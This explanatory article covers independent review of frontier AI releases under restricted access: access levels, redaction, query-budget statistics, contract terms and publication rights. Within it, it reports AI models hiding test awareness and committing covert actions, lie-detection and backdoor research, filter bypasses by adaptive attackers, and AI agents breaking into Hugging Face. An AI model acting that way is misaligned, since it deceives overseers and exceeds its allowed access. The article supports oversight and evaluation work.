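# Independent review of frontier AI releases under restricted access: controlled environments, separated sensitive material and redacted public conclusions

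## Why outside review of an AI release needs restricted access

In an independent review of a frontier AI release, people outside the company that built the model examine the company's grounds for calling it safe enough to release. The reviewers usually work under restricted access, which means they see confidential material, promise not to share most of it, and publish a conclusion that omits some of the evidence. The practice dates from about 2023, and companies and reviewers still disagree about its terms.

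"Frontier AI" means the most capable current systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best, so a model stops counting as frontier AI as its successors improve. The *developer* is the company that trains such a model or adds substantially to what an existing one can do. The developer also makes the *release decision*, which covers whether to make the model available, to whom, and with which safeguards. Safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and using filters to block them. Keeping a model for the developer's own staff is also a release decision, as is giving chosen customers a version with fewer safeguards.

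The developer justifies its release decision with a *release case*, meaning its claims, the evidence for them and the reasoning that connects the two. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, its members typically start by testing whether the model has a dangerous capability, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. If the model crosses a threshold in the developer's safety framework, staff add safeguards, test them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The resulting release case might consist of the claim that the model cannot meaningfully help anyone build a biological weapon, together with test results, assumptions about the attacker, and the conditions under which the claim holds.

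Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly verify or falsify, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. If she is right, a reviewer may have to spend the first days working out what the developer is claiming.

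### What counts as a challenge

Challenging a release decision means finding an error or gap that could change it. Many mistakes could not. For example, a wrong score changes nothing if the model was nowhere near passing the test, but the same error matters a great deal if the developer reports that its model fell just below a danger threshold. The Frontier Model Forum includes results close to a threshold among those it picks out for outsiders to re-run.

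Many challenges concern reasoning rather than numbers. The Forum's list of common flaws includes treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, as when testers fail to get dangerous instructions out of a model and the developer concludes that nobody can. A developer may also cite only the favourable results, rely on an unchecked assumption, or underestimate attackers when a simple trick would get past the safeguard.

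A good challenge need not stop the release. The developer may add a safeguard, restrict the model to fewer customers, or make a weaker claim about its safety. Brundage and colleagues describe cases in which government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. A failed safety argument also doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, judged that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion of very low risk, but that conclusion could still have been true.

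### Testing a model, reviewing an argument, auditing a company

Companies and journalists call outside reviewers evaluators, assessors or auditors more or less interchangeably, and the loose wording hides real differences in the work.

Some reviewers test the model with their own methods and report what it can do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company arranged for outside groups to test GPT-5 for deception and for its ability to work autonomously for long stretches, plan laboratory procedures and carry out offensive hacking. Groups working on biology and cybersecurity tested it with and without its safeguards. Several others could read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which may show signs of deliberate underperformance.

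Other reviewers read the developer's own tests and reasoning and judge whether the conclusion follows. OpenAI chose this form of review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. The worry was that a malicious actor could retrain it to be highly capable in biology or hacking, so OpenAI trained worst-case versions itself. Few organisations outside the big laboratories have the equipment to repeat that training, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise the procedure over several weeks. Their comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest.

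Auditing an organisation covers more than testing its models. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at how a company protects its models from theft, how its own staff use them, and who makes safety decisions and how. They argue that harm can come from a company even when each of its models tests well. For instance, a developer might examine a model carefully and then store its weights where a thief can reach them.

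The main subject here is the review of the developer's argument for release, with model tests treated as evidence for or against it. Reviewers need to examine the argument and test the model. The Frontier Model Forum warns that documents show safeguards as the developer designed them rather than as they run, and a reviewer who only reads documents will miss new ways around them. A tester who hasn't seen the developer's argument can show that a safeguard failed, but not how much the developer was relying on it.

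### Evidence that is also a weapon

Suppose a developer releases a model that is very good at finding security holes in software. The developer's case for release rests on the claim that a filter stops ordinary users from getting working attack code. A reviewer finds a way to phrase requests that gets past the filter, and the model writes code that breaks into a widely used web server. The phrasing and the code are the reviewer's best evidence, but anyone who reads them can repeat the attack. Both are *exploit detail*, which is information specific enough to help someone attack a system or get around a model's safeguards.

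If a reviewer publishes the details of a successful bypass, attackers get a tested method, perhaps before anyone has repaired the filter or the server. If the details stay secret, the public has only the developer's word that the filter works. Reporting only that somebody found a bypass helps a little, but it doesn't tell readers whether the bypass took an expert three weeks or a novice ten minutes, and the release decision may depend on that difference. Publishing evidence that a filter is strong poses a similar problem, because a convincing demonstration tends to include an account of how the filter works.

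The usual solution is restricted access, in which the reviewer examines the evidence and gives the public a judgement of it. The parties agree on *scoped access*, limited to the systems, documents, people and time that the reviewer needs to test stated claims. The reviewer often works in a *controlled environment*, a room or computer system that allows use of sensitive material but prevents the reviewer from freely copying it or taking it away. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets on similar terms with financial auditors, prospective buyers and penetration testers, whom they hire to find weaknesses by breaking into their systems.

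Cotra also objects to this because a field cannot develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Restricted review still leaves the public relying on judgement, though the reviewer's rather than the developer's. The comparison with financial audit is weakest here, because strangers can interpret an accountant's opinion by looking up the accounting rules behind it, and AI safety has no such rules yet. Until it does, reviewers will have to publish more about their methods and evidence than an accountant would to persuade anyone who does not already trust them.

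### Three reasons for secrecy

Developers have three different reasons for withholding material, and they often give them in one breath.

**Preventing misuse.** Publishing some material could help people harm outsiders. The hacking example is one case. Another is detailed accounts of how someone might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons, which developers already leave out of their public documents.

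**Protecting the developer's own security.** A description of a company's internal network, access keys or monitoring would help a thief steal a model or a saboteur work undetected. Sharing this material with reviewers creates another place to steal it from. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers took one of its access keys for public models in March 2026 and systematically probed its infrastructure in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. Developers therefore have some reason to worry about the security of documents they share with a small nonprofit.

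**Protecting commercial secrets.** Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information. Disclosing such information would hurt the developer's position against its rivals.

The same passage can be withheld for more than one reason. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company described the cuts as removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was commercially sensitive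 and might also show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. Both reasons may be sincere, but for a company about to sell shares to the public, both favored making the cuts, and an outsider cannot tell which one led to the decision.

The reasons for restricting access should be kept separate because they justify different amounts of secrecy. Exploit details become much less dangerous once the vulnerability is fixed, so a reviewer may be able to publish them later. Trade secrets must be kept from competitors, but a government official with no stake in the industry can read them without harming the developer. Commercial secrecy also deserves the most suspicion, since the developer profits from it and the same passage can be both a trade secret and an embarrassment. Contracts tend to blur these distinctions.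 The sample terms that OpenAI published in 2025 define as confidential any information about the company's business, finances, products, customers, technology or research, along with the reviewer's own work product and the terms of the agreement, so a working exploit and a customer list get the same treatment.

### The layers of a report

Reviewers and developers handle the conflict by writing the report in layers. The *full version* contains everything. Brundage and colleagues would give it to the company's executives and board and, in some cases, to regulators. It may include *segregated sections*, which are kept in a separate document that only named recipients may read. The *public version* is what remains after *redaction*, the removal of passages from the copy that others receive.

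In the hacking example, the segregated section would hold the phrasing and the attack code, and its readers might be two of the reviewers and the engineers who have to repair the filter. The board would read in the full version how the reviewer got past the filter, how reliably, and how this affects the case for release, without needing the code. The public would learn that a reviewer had defeated the filter, roughly how much skill it took, and whether the developer had fixed the filter.

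Developers' own safety reports also come in more and less restricted versions, and a reviewer who has seen more than one can compare them. Sometimes the difference is small. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an earlier review had used a copy of an Anthropic report with five passages that were missing from the public text. The difference can also affect the overall picture in a way that readers of the public version alone could not know. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR read both the private and public versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and judged that the public one understated how much the company's progress was speeding up.

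Withheld information is *material* if it could change the conclusion or a reader's confidence in it. A *redaction statement* is the public note of what the authors withheld, why, who saw it and whether it was material. Some are only one sentence long. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the start that none of the companies had redacted anything important to the conclusions, except where noted.

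### From test access to embedded reviewers

In 2023 and 2024, outsiders mostly got a limited chance to test models. OpenAI let outside groups, including METR (then called ARC Evals), evaluate early versions of GPT-4 before its launch in March 2023. METR warned that to make a reliable judgement, testers would need access to the final version and would need to train it further themselves. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes this early work with OpenAI, Anthropic and others as informal pilots that fell well short of formal oversight. In early 2024, Google DeepMind let outside groups query a test version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks and turn its safety filters down or off. Testers learned about the models but little about the developers' reasons for releasing them.

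Reviewers gained access to the reasoning in 2025. For a review published that October, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees. The following March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR had the unredacted text and also assessed whether Anthropic's reasons for its redactions were good.

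An *embedded reviewer* works inside the developer for a period, with access to internal systems and staff. Developers began hosting such reviewers in the autumn of 2026. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. One of these, Apollo Research, sent a team of six for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Another, Transluce, agreed to spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

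Most of these arrangements are voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. But the blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit outside evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* gives more weight to political pressure after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer. Both accounts can be true, because a company can be under heavy pressure without having a legal duty. It still chooses its reviewers and negotiates what they may see.

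The developer also negotiates what reviewers may publish, and this was openly disputed by October 2026. Contracts therefore define *publication review*, the developer's right to read a reviewer's text before publication, which may let the developer only redact material or also veto publication. They also specify when a reviewer may rely on an *attestation*, a formal statement by the developer that something is true, without checking it fully. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's terms much narrower than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

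## Working out what the reviewer needs to see

Developers and reviewers will make more progress if they start from the developer's claims about the model and work out what a reviewer would have to see to prove them wrong. Altman's promise of "employee-like access" did little to specify what reviewers would see, because a company's billing clerk and its head of safety are both employees but have access to very different information.

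### From a claim to the access it needs

A reviewer can do this in four steps:

1. Write down every claim the release rests on, with its conditions: which version of the model, which safeguards, what kind of user or attacker.
2. For each claim, describe an observation that would show it to be false.
3. Find the least access with which a competent reviewer could make that observation.
4. Ask whether the claim could still be false if the reviewer looked with that access and found nothing. If so, ask for more access or a weaker claim.

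A reviewer checking the claim that a model cannot write working attack code needs a version that doesn't refuse, because a refusal doesn't show that the model is unable to write the code. If the claim is instead that a filter stops users from getting such code, the reviewer needs the filter switched on, in the settings that customers will get. A clean result from one test is no evidence for the other claim, even though the two claims sound alike.

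*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a case where investigators had too little access for what they were investigating. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the only outside investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, so they could not test whether it would do the same again in a similar situation.

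Limiting scoped access to what the claims require also suits the developer. If the developer refuses access needed to test a claim, the reviewer can list that claim as untested. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to go further and draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as they say standards in other fields of assurance already provide.

### What each kind of access can reveal

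A reviewer using the ordinary interface sends requests and reads the answers as a customer would. This is enough to find failures in the released product, but it's a poor way to learn what the model can do, because safeguards hide some abilities and limits on the number of requests may leave the reviewer with too few results. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes versions with fewer safeguards even in its most basic level of access. Reviewers may get a "helpful-only" model, which has not had the training that makes it refuse, and permission to switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. They may also read the model's chain of thought, which can help them tell a refusal from real inability.

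Researchers call all of this *black-box* access, because the tester sees only what goes into the model and what comes out. *Grey-box* access gives the tester a little more. This might include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each possible next word, or the scores the filters gave a request. The tester might also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on chosen examples, which can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed. *White-box* access covers the model's full internal workings, including its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and its gradients, which show how a small change inside the model would alter its output.

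Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access reduces false negatives, cases where testers miss a dangerous ability. Testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so a black-box result depends heavily on which prompting techniques they use. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

Other claims cannot be checked from the model's answers, so the reviewer needs documents, and their level of detail matters as much as their subject. A developer can disclose its internal test results as a yes-or-no attestation, as a description of methods and sample sizes, or as full reports with transcripts. OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. With transcripts, a reviewer could also have checked whether a low score came from a weak model or a broken test.

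Logs and interviews show whether people did what the documents describe. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs, and to ask staff how they make decisions in practice. They also propose compute accounting, which checks for undisclosed large training runs by tracking how a company used its computing power. They admit that this is technically hard, and that auditors doing less thorough work will mostly have to trust claims about computing power.

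Reviewers also need their own computing power and enough time to use it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, includes both. Under Appendix 3 (as published at artificialintelligenceact.eu), testers should have enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and engineering help to find software bugs that make a model look weaker than it is. Charnock and colleagues report that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build the tools a model needs to show its full ability, or repeat runs that went wrong. A reviewer with one week gains little from a thousand pages of documents, but log-probabilities may help because they give a precise estimate from fewer queries.

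### How far a query budget goes

Suppose a reviewer sends a filtered model *n* requests for attack code and the filter blocks every one. The filter may still fail sometimes. If it fails on a fraction *p* of such requests, and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* blocks in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

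Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

If there are no failures, 300 tests support the claim that the filter fails less than 1% of the time, and 3,000 tests support a claim of less than 0.1%. A filter that failed 1% of the time would still pass all 300 tests about one time in twenty. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, or roughly 0.16% for 3,000 tests. Even a low failure rate can matter at scale, because a filter that fails on 0.1% of a million exploit requests lets 1,000 through.

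The calculation requires independent tests. If a reviewer writes 30 requests and rewords each one a hundred times, the 3,000 results may provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests, and 30 tests without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 10%. The tests must also be representative of the requests the model will receive after release.

Adaptive attackers violate both assumptions. They use each refusal as a clue for changing the next request, so each attempt depends on the one before, and they don't choose requests at random. If a phrasing that defeats the filter turns up in one random request in a million, a reviewer who sends 3,000 random requests has a 0.3% chance of hitting it. An attacker who finds it by searching can use it every time and post it online, and the failure rate among attackers may then rise from almost zero to almost 100% in an afternoon,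 even though the filter hasn't changed.

The 3/*n* bound therefore supports a claim about ordinary misuse but not one about determined attack. For determined attack, a reviewer can report effort, such as how many skilled people tried, for how long, and with what tools and knowledge. Signatories to the Code must ensure that their tests draw out the model's abilities at least as skilfully as the attackers they are worried about could. No number of failed attempts can prove that no bypass exists, because a single bypass would refute that claim, however low the success rate.

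### Whether queries can replace deeper access

A reviewer who has trouble getting deeper access might try to compensate with more queries. Goyal and colleagues tested how well this works by training small neural networks to act as simulated auditors. They varied together how much of the audited model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was, then looked for combinations that performed equally well. Where more queries make up for less access, a developer and a reviewer can negotiate how much of each the reviewer gets.

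The researchers' simulated auditors first estimated how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers and gave the auditors between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. For moderately large auditors, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access to the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference in treatment is calculated from two averages of the model's outputs, and an auditor can see those outputs without access to the model's internals.

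They then had the auditors try to detect a cheating developer, one who answers a query with the model's response to some other input. Auditors that saw only the model's final yes-or-no prediction did no better than guessing, however large they were and however many queries they had, because a plausible false answer looks the same to them as a true one. Performance improved when the auditors also saw the raw score behind the prediction, and improved again when they saw some of the model's internal layers.

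Lie detection came closest to the work of a frontier AI review. The researchers tested auditors on four language models whose weights anyone can download, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. An auditor's score was the probability that it would rank a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Auditors with 3,000 example conversations and no access to the model's internal layers scored 0.90 on average. With access to one layer, they scored 0.92 with 100 examples and 0.98 with 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Mistral was the exception among the four models, because more examples could make up for missing layers and deeper layers kept helping.

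However, these auditors had trained on models with hidden instructions to lie. When the researchers tested them on other kinds of lies, such as a model falsely denying that it knows something, the best-equipped auditors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More examples often made this worse, perhaps because the auditors had become too attuned to the signs of one kind of lie.

The results depend on some generous assumptions. The researchers had labelled examples of lies and honest replies to train on, which a reviewer of an unreleased model may lack. "Compute" in the study means the size of the auditor's own network, so the results don't show how many chips a reviewer needs. The trade-off charts plot the best of 64 runs, and a better audit method might achieve more with the same resources. None of the tasks involved getting a model to do something dangerous, so a reviewer can't assume the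 measured trade-offs apply to a hacking test. The finding that the value of access depends on the question does carry over, and it is a good reason to start from the claim.

### The argument over model internals

Reviewers disagree with developers most sharply about white-box access. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with Brundage's organisation AVERI, argues for such access because of *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and behave differently in each. If a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, it could pass every black-box test and misbehave after release.

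Apollo's best evidence that speculation about being tested can itself improve a model's behaviour comes from an experiment with OpenAI on the o3 model. The researchers edited the model's reasoning as it worked. When they removed passages speculating about being in a test, the rate of covert actions (concealed misbehaviour) rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

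Reading a model's reasoning reveals its suspicion that it is being tested only if the model writes that suspicion down. Anthropic examined the activations of its model Claude Mythos Preview and found unwritten signs of evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. Apollo Research concludes that outside testers need at least the raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with reduced safeguards, and activations. It also asks that outsiders get access equivalent to what a developer's own staff used in their tests, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Some developers can adjust a model internally to make it less likely to recognize tests, and Apollo wants outside testers to be able to do the same.

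Goyal and colleagues report that developers resist deeper access because it could expose trade secrets and private data. Charnock and colleagues cite work showing that a tester can deduce parts of a model's design from log-probabilities alone. With activations and gradients, a skilled tester might reconstruct some of the weights. Fine-tuning also produces dangerous material, such as training examples that remove a model's safeguards. A dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Reviewers who work for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

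Both groups of researchers reply that developers can manage these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers while testers query the internals through a restricted interface, or by having testers work on site. This is reasonable but incomplete. Apollo leaves the technical details for researchers to work out, and Charnock and colleagues, writing in January 2026, found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model. A developer that agreed to provide this access might therefore have to build the system first. Apollo also tests models as a business, so it would benefit from the access it recommends.

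The paper's evidence supports some of its requests better than others. The o3 experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which a developer could permit without exposing any activations. The lie detectors that did badly on unfamiliar lies had full access to the internal layers, so seeing the activations doesn't guarantee that a reviewer can interpret them. The request for parity is the hardest to refuse, because if a developer cites its own study of activations as evidence that a model is safe, a reviewer who cannot see activations has to take that evidence on trust.

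### Access levels and the EU Code

Deciding what access a reviewer needs for each claim takes time, and two groups have proposed standard packages of access. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels (AL), each including everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the EU Code, on the authors' reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, visible reasoning, and filters on or off | Instructions given to the model, topics in its training data, assertions about internal tests, how the filters work and perform | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
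| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds tool settings and detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and direct access to the filters | Adds the contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and the thresholds at which filters act | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

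They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large gains in ability, and AL3 for even larger gains or when the release decision depends on the result. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers today.

The last column is meant to fill a gap in the Code. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Those that sign must give qualified outside evaluators "adequate access", including activations, gradients and visible reasoning "as appropriate", but the Code doesn't specify when each is appropriate. Charnock and colleagues note that it recognises three standards for what counts as appropriate: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. The glossary of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines the state of the art as the forefront of research,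 governance and technology, beyond best practice. The researchers matched each standard with access that developers had already given outsiders, or had not yet tried giving.

This reading is useful, but it has no official force. The researchers relied on public information, so developers may already give more access than the researchers know of. They also warn that meeting one of the standards does not guarantee compliance. They treat 20 business days as a minimum, whereas the Code offers it as an example of what suits most risks and methods. Outside testers have often had about a week. The standard is also tied to current practice, so if all developers give reviewers very little access, that becomes best practice.

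### How much confidence each review can give

Brundage and colleagues start instead with how much a reader should believe the result. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AAL) apply to audits of a whole company, and each level again adds information to the one before.

| Level | Duration | Information | Confidence | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, visible reasoning, some internal documents, the company's written statements | No glaring problems found, with heavy reliance on the company's word | Abilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between documents and practice |
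| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across several teams | Conclusions rest mainly on evidence the auditor gathered | Problems in areas not sampled, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, detailed logs, any relevant employee | Conclusions very likely to be true | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
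| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections, unannounced visits by several independent teams | Conclusions hold even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing through the interface produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could report that they had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. Brundage and colleagues guess, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and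 AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon.

The two scales define their levels differently. Brundage and colleagues include logits, the raw scores behind log-probabilities, in AAL-1, while Charnock and colleagues don't provide log-probabilities until AL2. A reader who sees "level 1" in a report therefore needs to know which scale it refers to. Both scales help reviewers describe the access they had and help outsiders compare reviews. Neither replaces matching access to claims, since a reviewer could have every activation in the model and still not know whether the developer repaired a bypass found last month.

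### An invented example

Calder is an imaginary developer that plans to release an imaginary model, Calder 5, which is very good at programming. Its release case rests on three claims:

- **The attack claim:** Calder 5 cannot complete a network attack unaided.
- **The blocking claim:** its safeguards block exploit requests.
- **The patching claim:** no serious bypass remains unpatched.

The reviewer can't test any of these as written, and begins by asking Calder what the words mean. They agree that a network attack means taking control of a simulated company network from an outside connection, with no human help. "Block" means fewer than one in 1,000 requests for working exploit code succeed. A serious bypass is any repeatable method of getting such code from the release version, and it counts as unpatched for as long as it works.

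| Claim | What would show it false | Least access that could reveal this | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | One complete, unaided attack on the simulated network | A version without refusals or filters, its raw reasoning, the tools and computing power a capable attacker would have, and several weeks. If the model seems to recognise the test or hold back, fine-tuning or activations as well | What the model could do with better tools that someone builds later |
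| Blocking | More successful requests than a rate of one in 1,000 would explain | The release version with its safeguards on, at least 3,000 independent and realistic requests, and no daily limit that prevents them | The success rate of attackers who adapt |
| Patching | A bypass that still works on the release version | Calder's full record of reported bypasses and repairs, interviews with the staff who handle them, and the release version to retry each one | Bypasses that nobody has found or reported |

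Calder first offers two weeks of access to the ordinary interface with safeguards on. The reviewer could use this to test the blocking claim if the request limit allowed it. A lucky discovery might disprove either of the other two claims, but finding nothing in two weeks would do little to support them. The reviewer therefore asks for the version without refusals and for the bypass records.

How thoroughly the reviewer should test a claim depends on how much the case for release relies on it. If Calder 5 can't carry out an attack itself, a leaky filter matters less, though the model might still help a human attacker. If it can, the release depends almost entirely on the safeguards, and 3,000 clean requests are not enough, because the attackers Calder most needs to stop will adapt. The Code also requires developers to test a safeguard more thoroughly the more they rely on it in judging a risk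 acceptable.

The reviewer can check the patching claim without access to the model's internals, but the evidence for it may be the hardest to get. The reviewer has to read a list of every known way around Calder's safeguards, including any that still work.

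## Agreeing who chooses, pays and publishes

Calder will not hand over a list of working bypasses until it knows who will read it and what they may publish. The reviewer should be just as reluctant to begin before knowing whether it can publish an unfavorable result. If the reviewer leaves the publication terms until the end, it will have to negotiate them after spending weeks on the work, while the developer can still cut off access.

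### Terms to settle before the work starts

The two sides need answers to seven questions:

- Who selects the reviewing organisation, and who approves the people it sends?
- Who pays, and does the payment depend on anything?
- What other business do the two sides do with each other?
- What must the reviewer keep confidential, and for how long?
- Who decides what the reviewer publishes?
- How long may the developer spend reading a draft and repairing the faults it describes?
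- What may each side say, and keep, if the other withdraws?

Anthropic and OpenAI have so far chosen their own reviewers. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, in its latest agreements, also approves each member of the review team in many cases. A developer has good reason to vet people before giving them access to an unreleased model, but it could also use this power to exclude a specialist whose scrutiny it wants to avoid. The parties can limit this by agreeing on grounds for refusal, such as a failed security check or a pending job with a rival, and by letting the reviewer report how many people the developer rejected.

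OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and promises that no payment depends on the results. Some decline. METR takes no compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models, including for its own research and engineering. A reviewer that refuses money still depends on developers, because a group that examines unreleased models has no work without access to them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

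Confidentiality clauses can keep a reviewer's results secret even after a model is released. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, confidential information includes the outputs of any model, or version of a model, that the public cannot use on the day the reviewer wants to publish. Calder's reviewer will test a version of Calder 5 that doesn't refuse requests, and Calder will never sell that version, so such a clause would keep the results confidential after the launch. If the results were bad enough to make Calder cancel the release, the clause would cover everything the reviewer had found. Another excerpt ends the duty of confidence after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the model will no longer be at the frontier.

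Deadlines matter because a developer with unlimited time to read a draft can block it without objecting. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix findings before a reviewer publishes them. This is reasonable for a working bypass, which attackers could use immediately, but much less so for a finding that the developer's reasoning is weak, which attackers can't use. A contract can set a fixed number of days, after which the reviewer may publish everything except the exploit detail. If the review is meant to influence the release, that period should end before the release.

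The agreement should cover early withdrawal, which is easy to overlook while the parties are on good terms. If Calder ends the review early, the reviewer should be free to publish that fact and its findings so far. If the reviewer withdraws, it should return the material and keep confidential information secret, and Calder should not be able to cite the unfinished review as an endorsement. A clause cannot easily address the case where a developer lets the reviewer finish but never invites it back. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI and stood by their findings. But according to Reuters, they told readers that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting.

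### Four grades of publication right

Suppose Calder's reviewer sends 3,000 requests for exploit code and 45 of them succeed. Calder had claimed that fewer than one in 1,000 would, which would mean about three at most. In the draft report, the reviewer gives the number, describes the phrasing that worked best, and concludes that Calder's claim is false. What the public learns depends on which right Calder negotiated.

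With **full approval**, nothing appears until Calder agrees to the text. Calder can remove the number, ask for "false" to become "in need of further work", or block publication by not replying. OpenAI's 2025 excerpts require written approval before any publication, and the company says it reviews texts for confidentiality and accuracy. METR (2026) disclosed in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. There seems to be less reason for a communications department to approve a safety finding than for a lawyer to check the text for secrets.

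With a **veto**, Calder can stop the report but has no right to rewrite it. Anthropic held a veto over METR's March 2026 review of its sabotage report. A veto can work much like full approval, because Calder can name the sentences that would make it use the veto, and a reviewer who wants to publish anything will probably change them.

Full approval and a veto also distort the overall record. If a developer commissions ten reviews, three find serious failures, and the developer blocks two of those, readers see eight reports with one failure. The apparent failure rate is 12.5% instead of 30%, even if every published report is accurate. Announcing each review when it starts would help, because people could ask about any that were never published.

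With **redaction only**, Calder can cut passages on agreed grounds but must leave the conclusion in. Calder would certainly cut the phrasing, and should. The contract's definition of the grounds determines whether it can also cut the number of successes. Goyal and colleagues note that OpenAI could redact any non-public information in the Hugging Face inquiry. A definition that broad would cover the 45 successes, and the reviewer could then publish only that the blocking claim is false. If the cuts are not marked, readers may reasonably conclude that the reviewer had no evidence.

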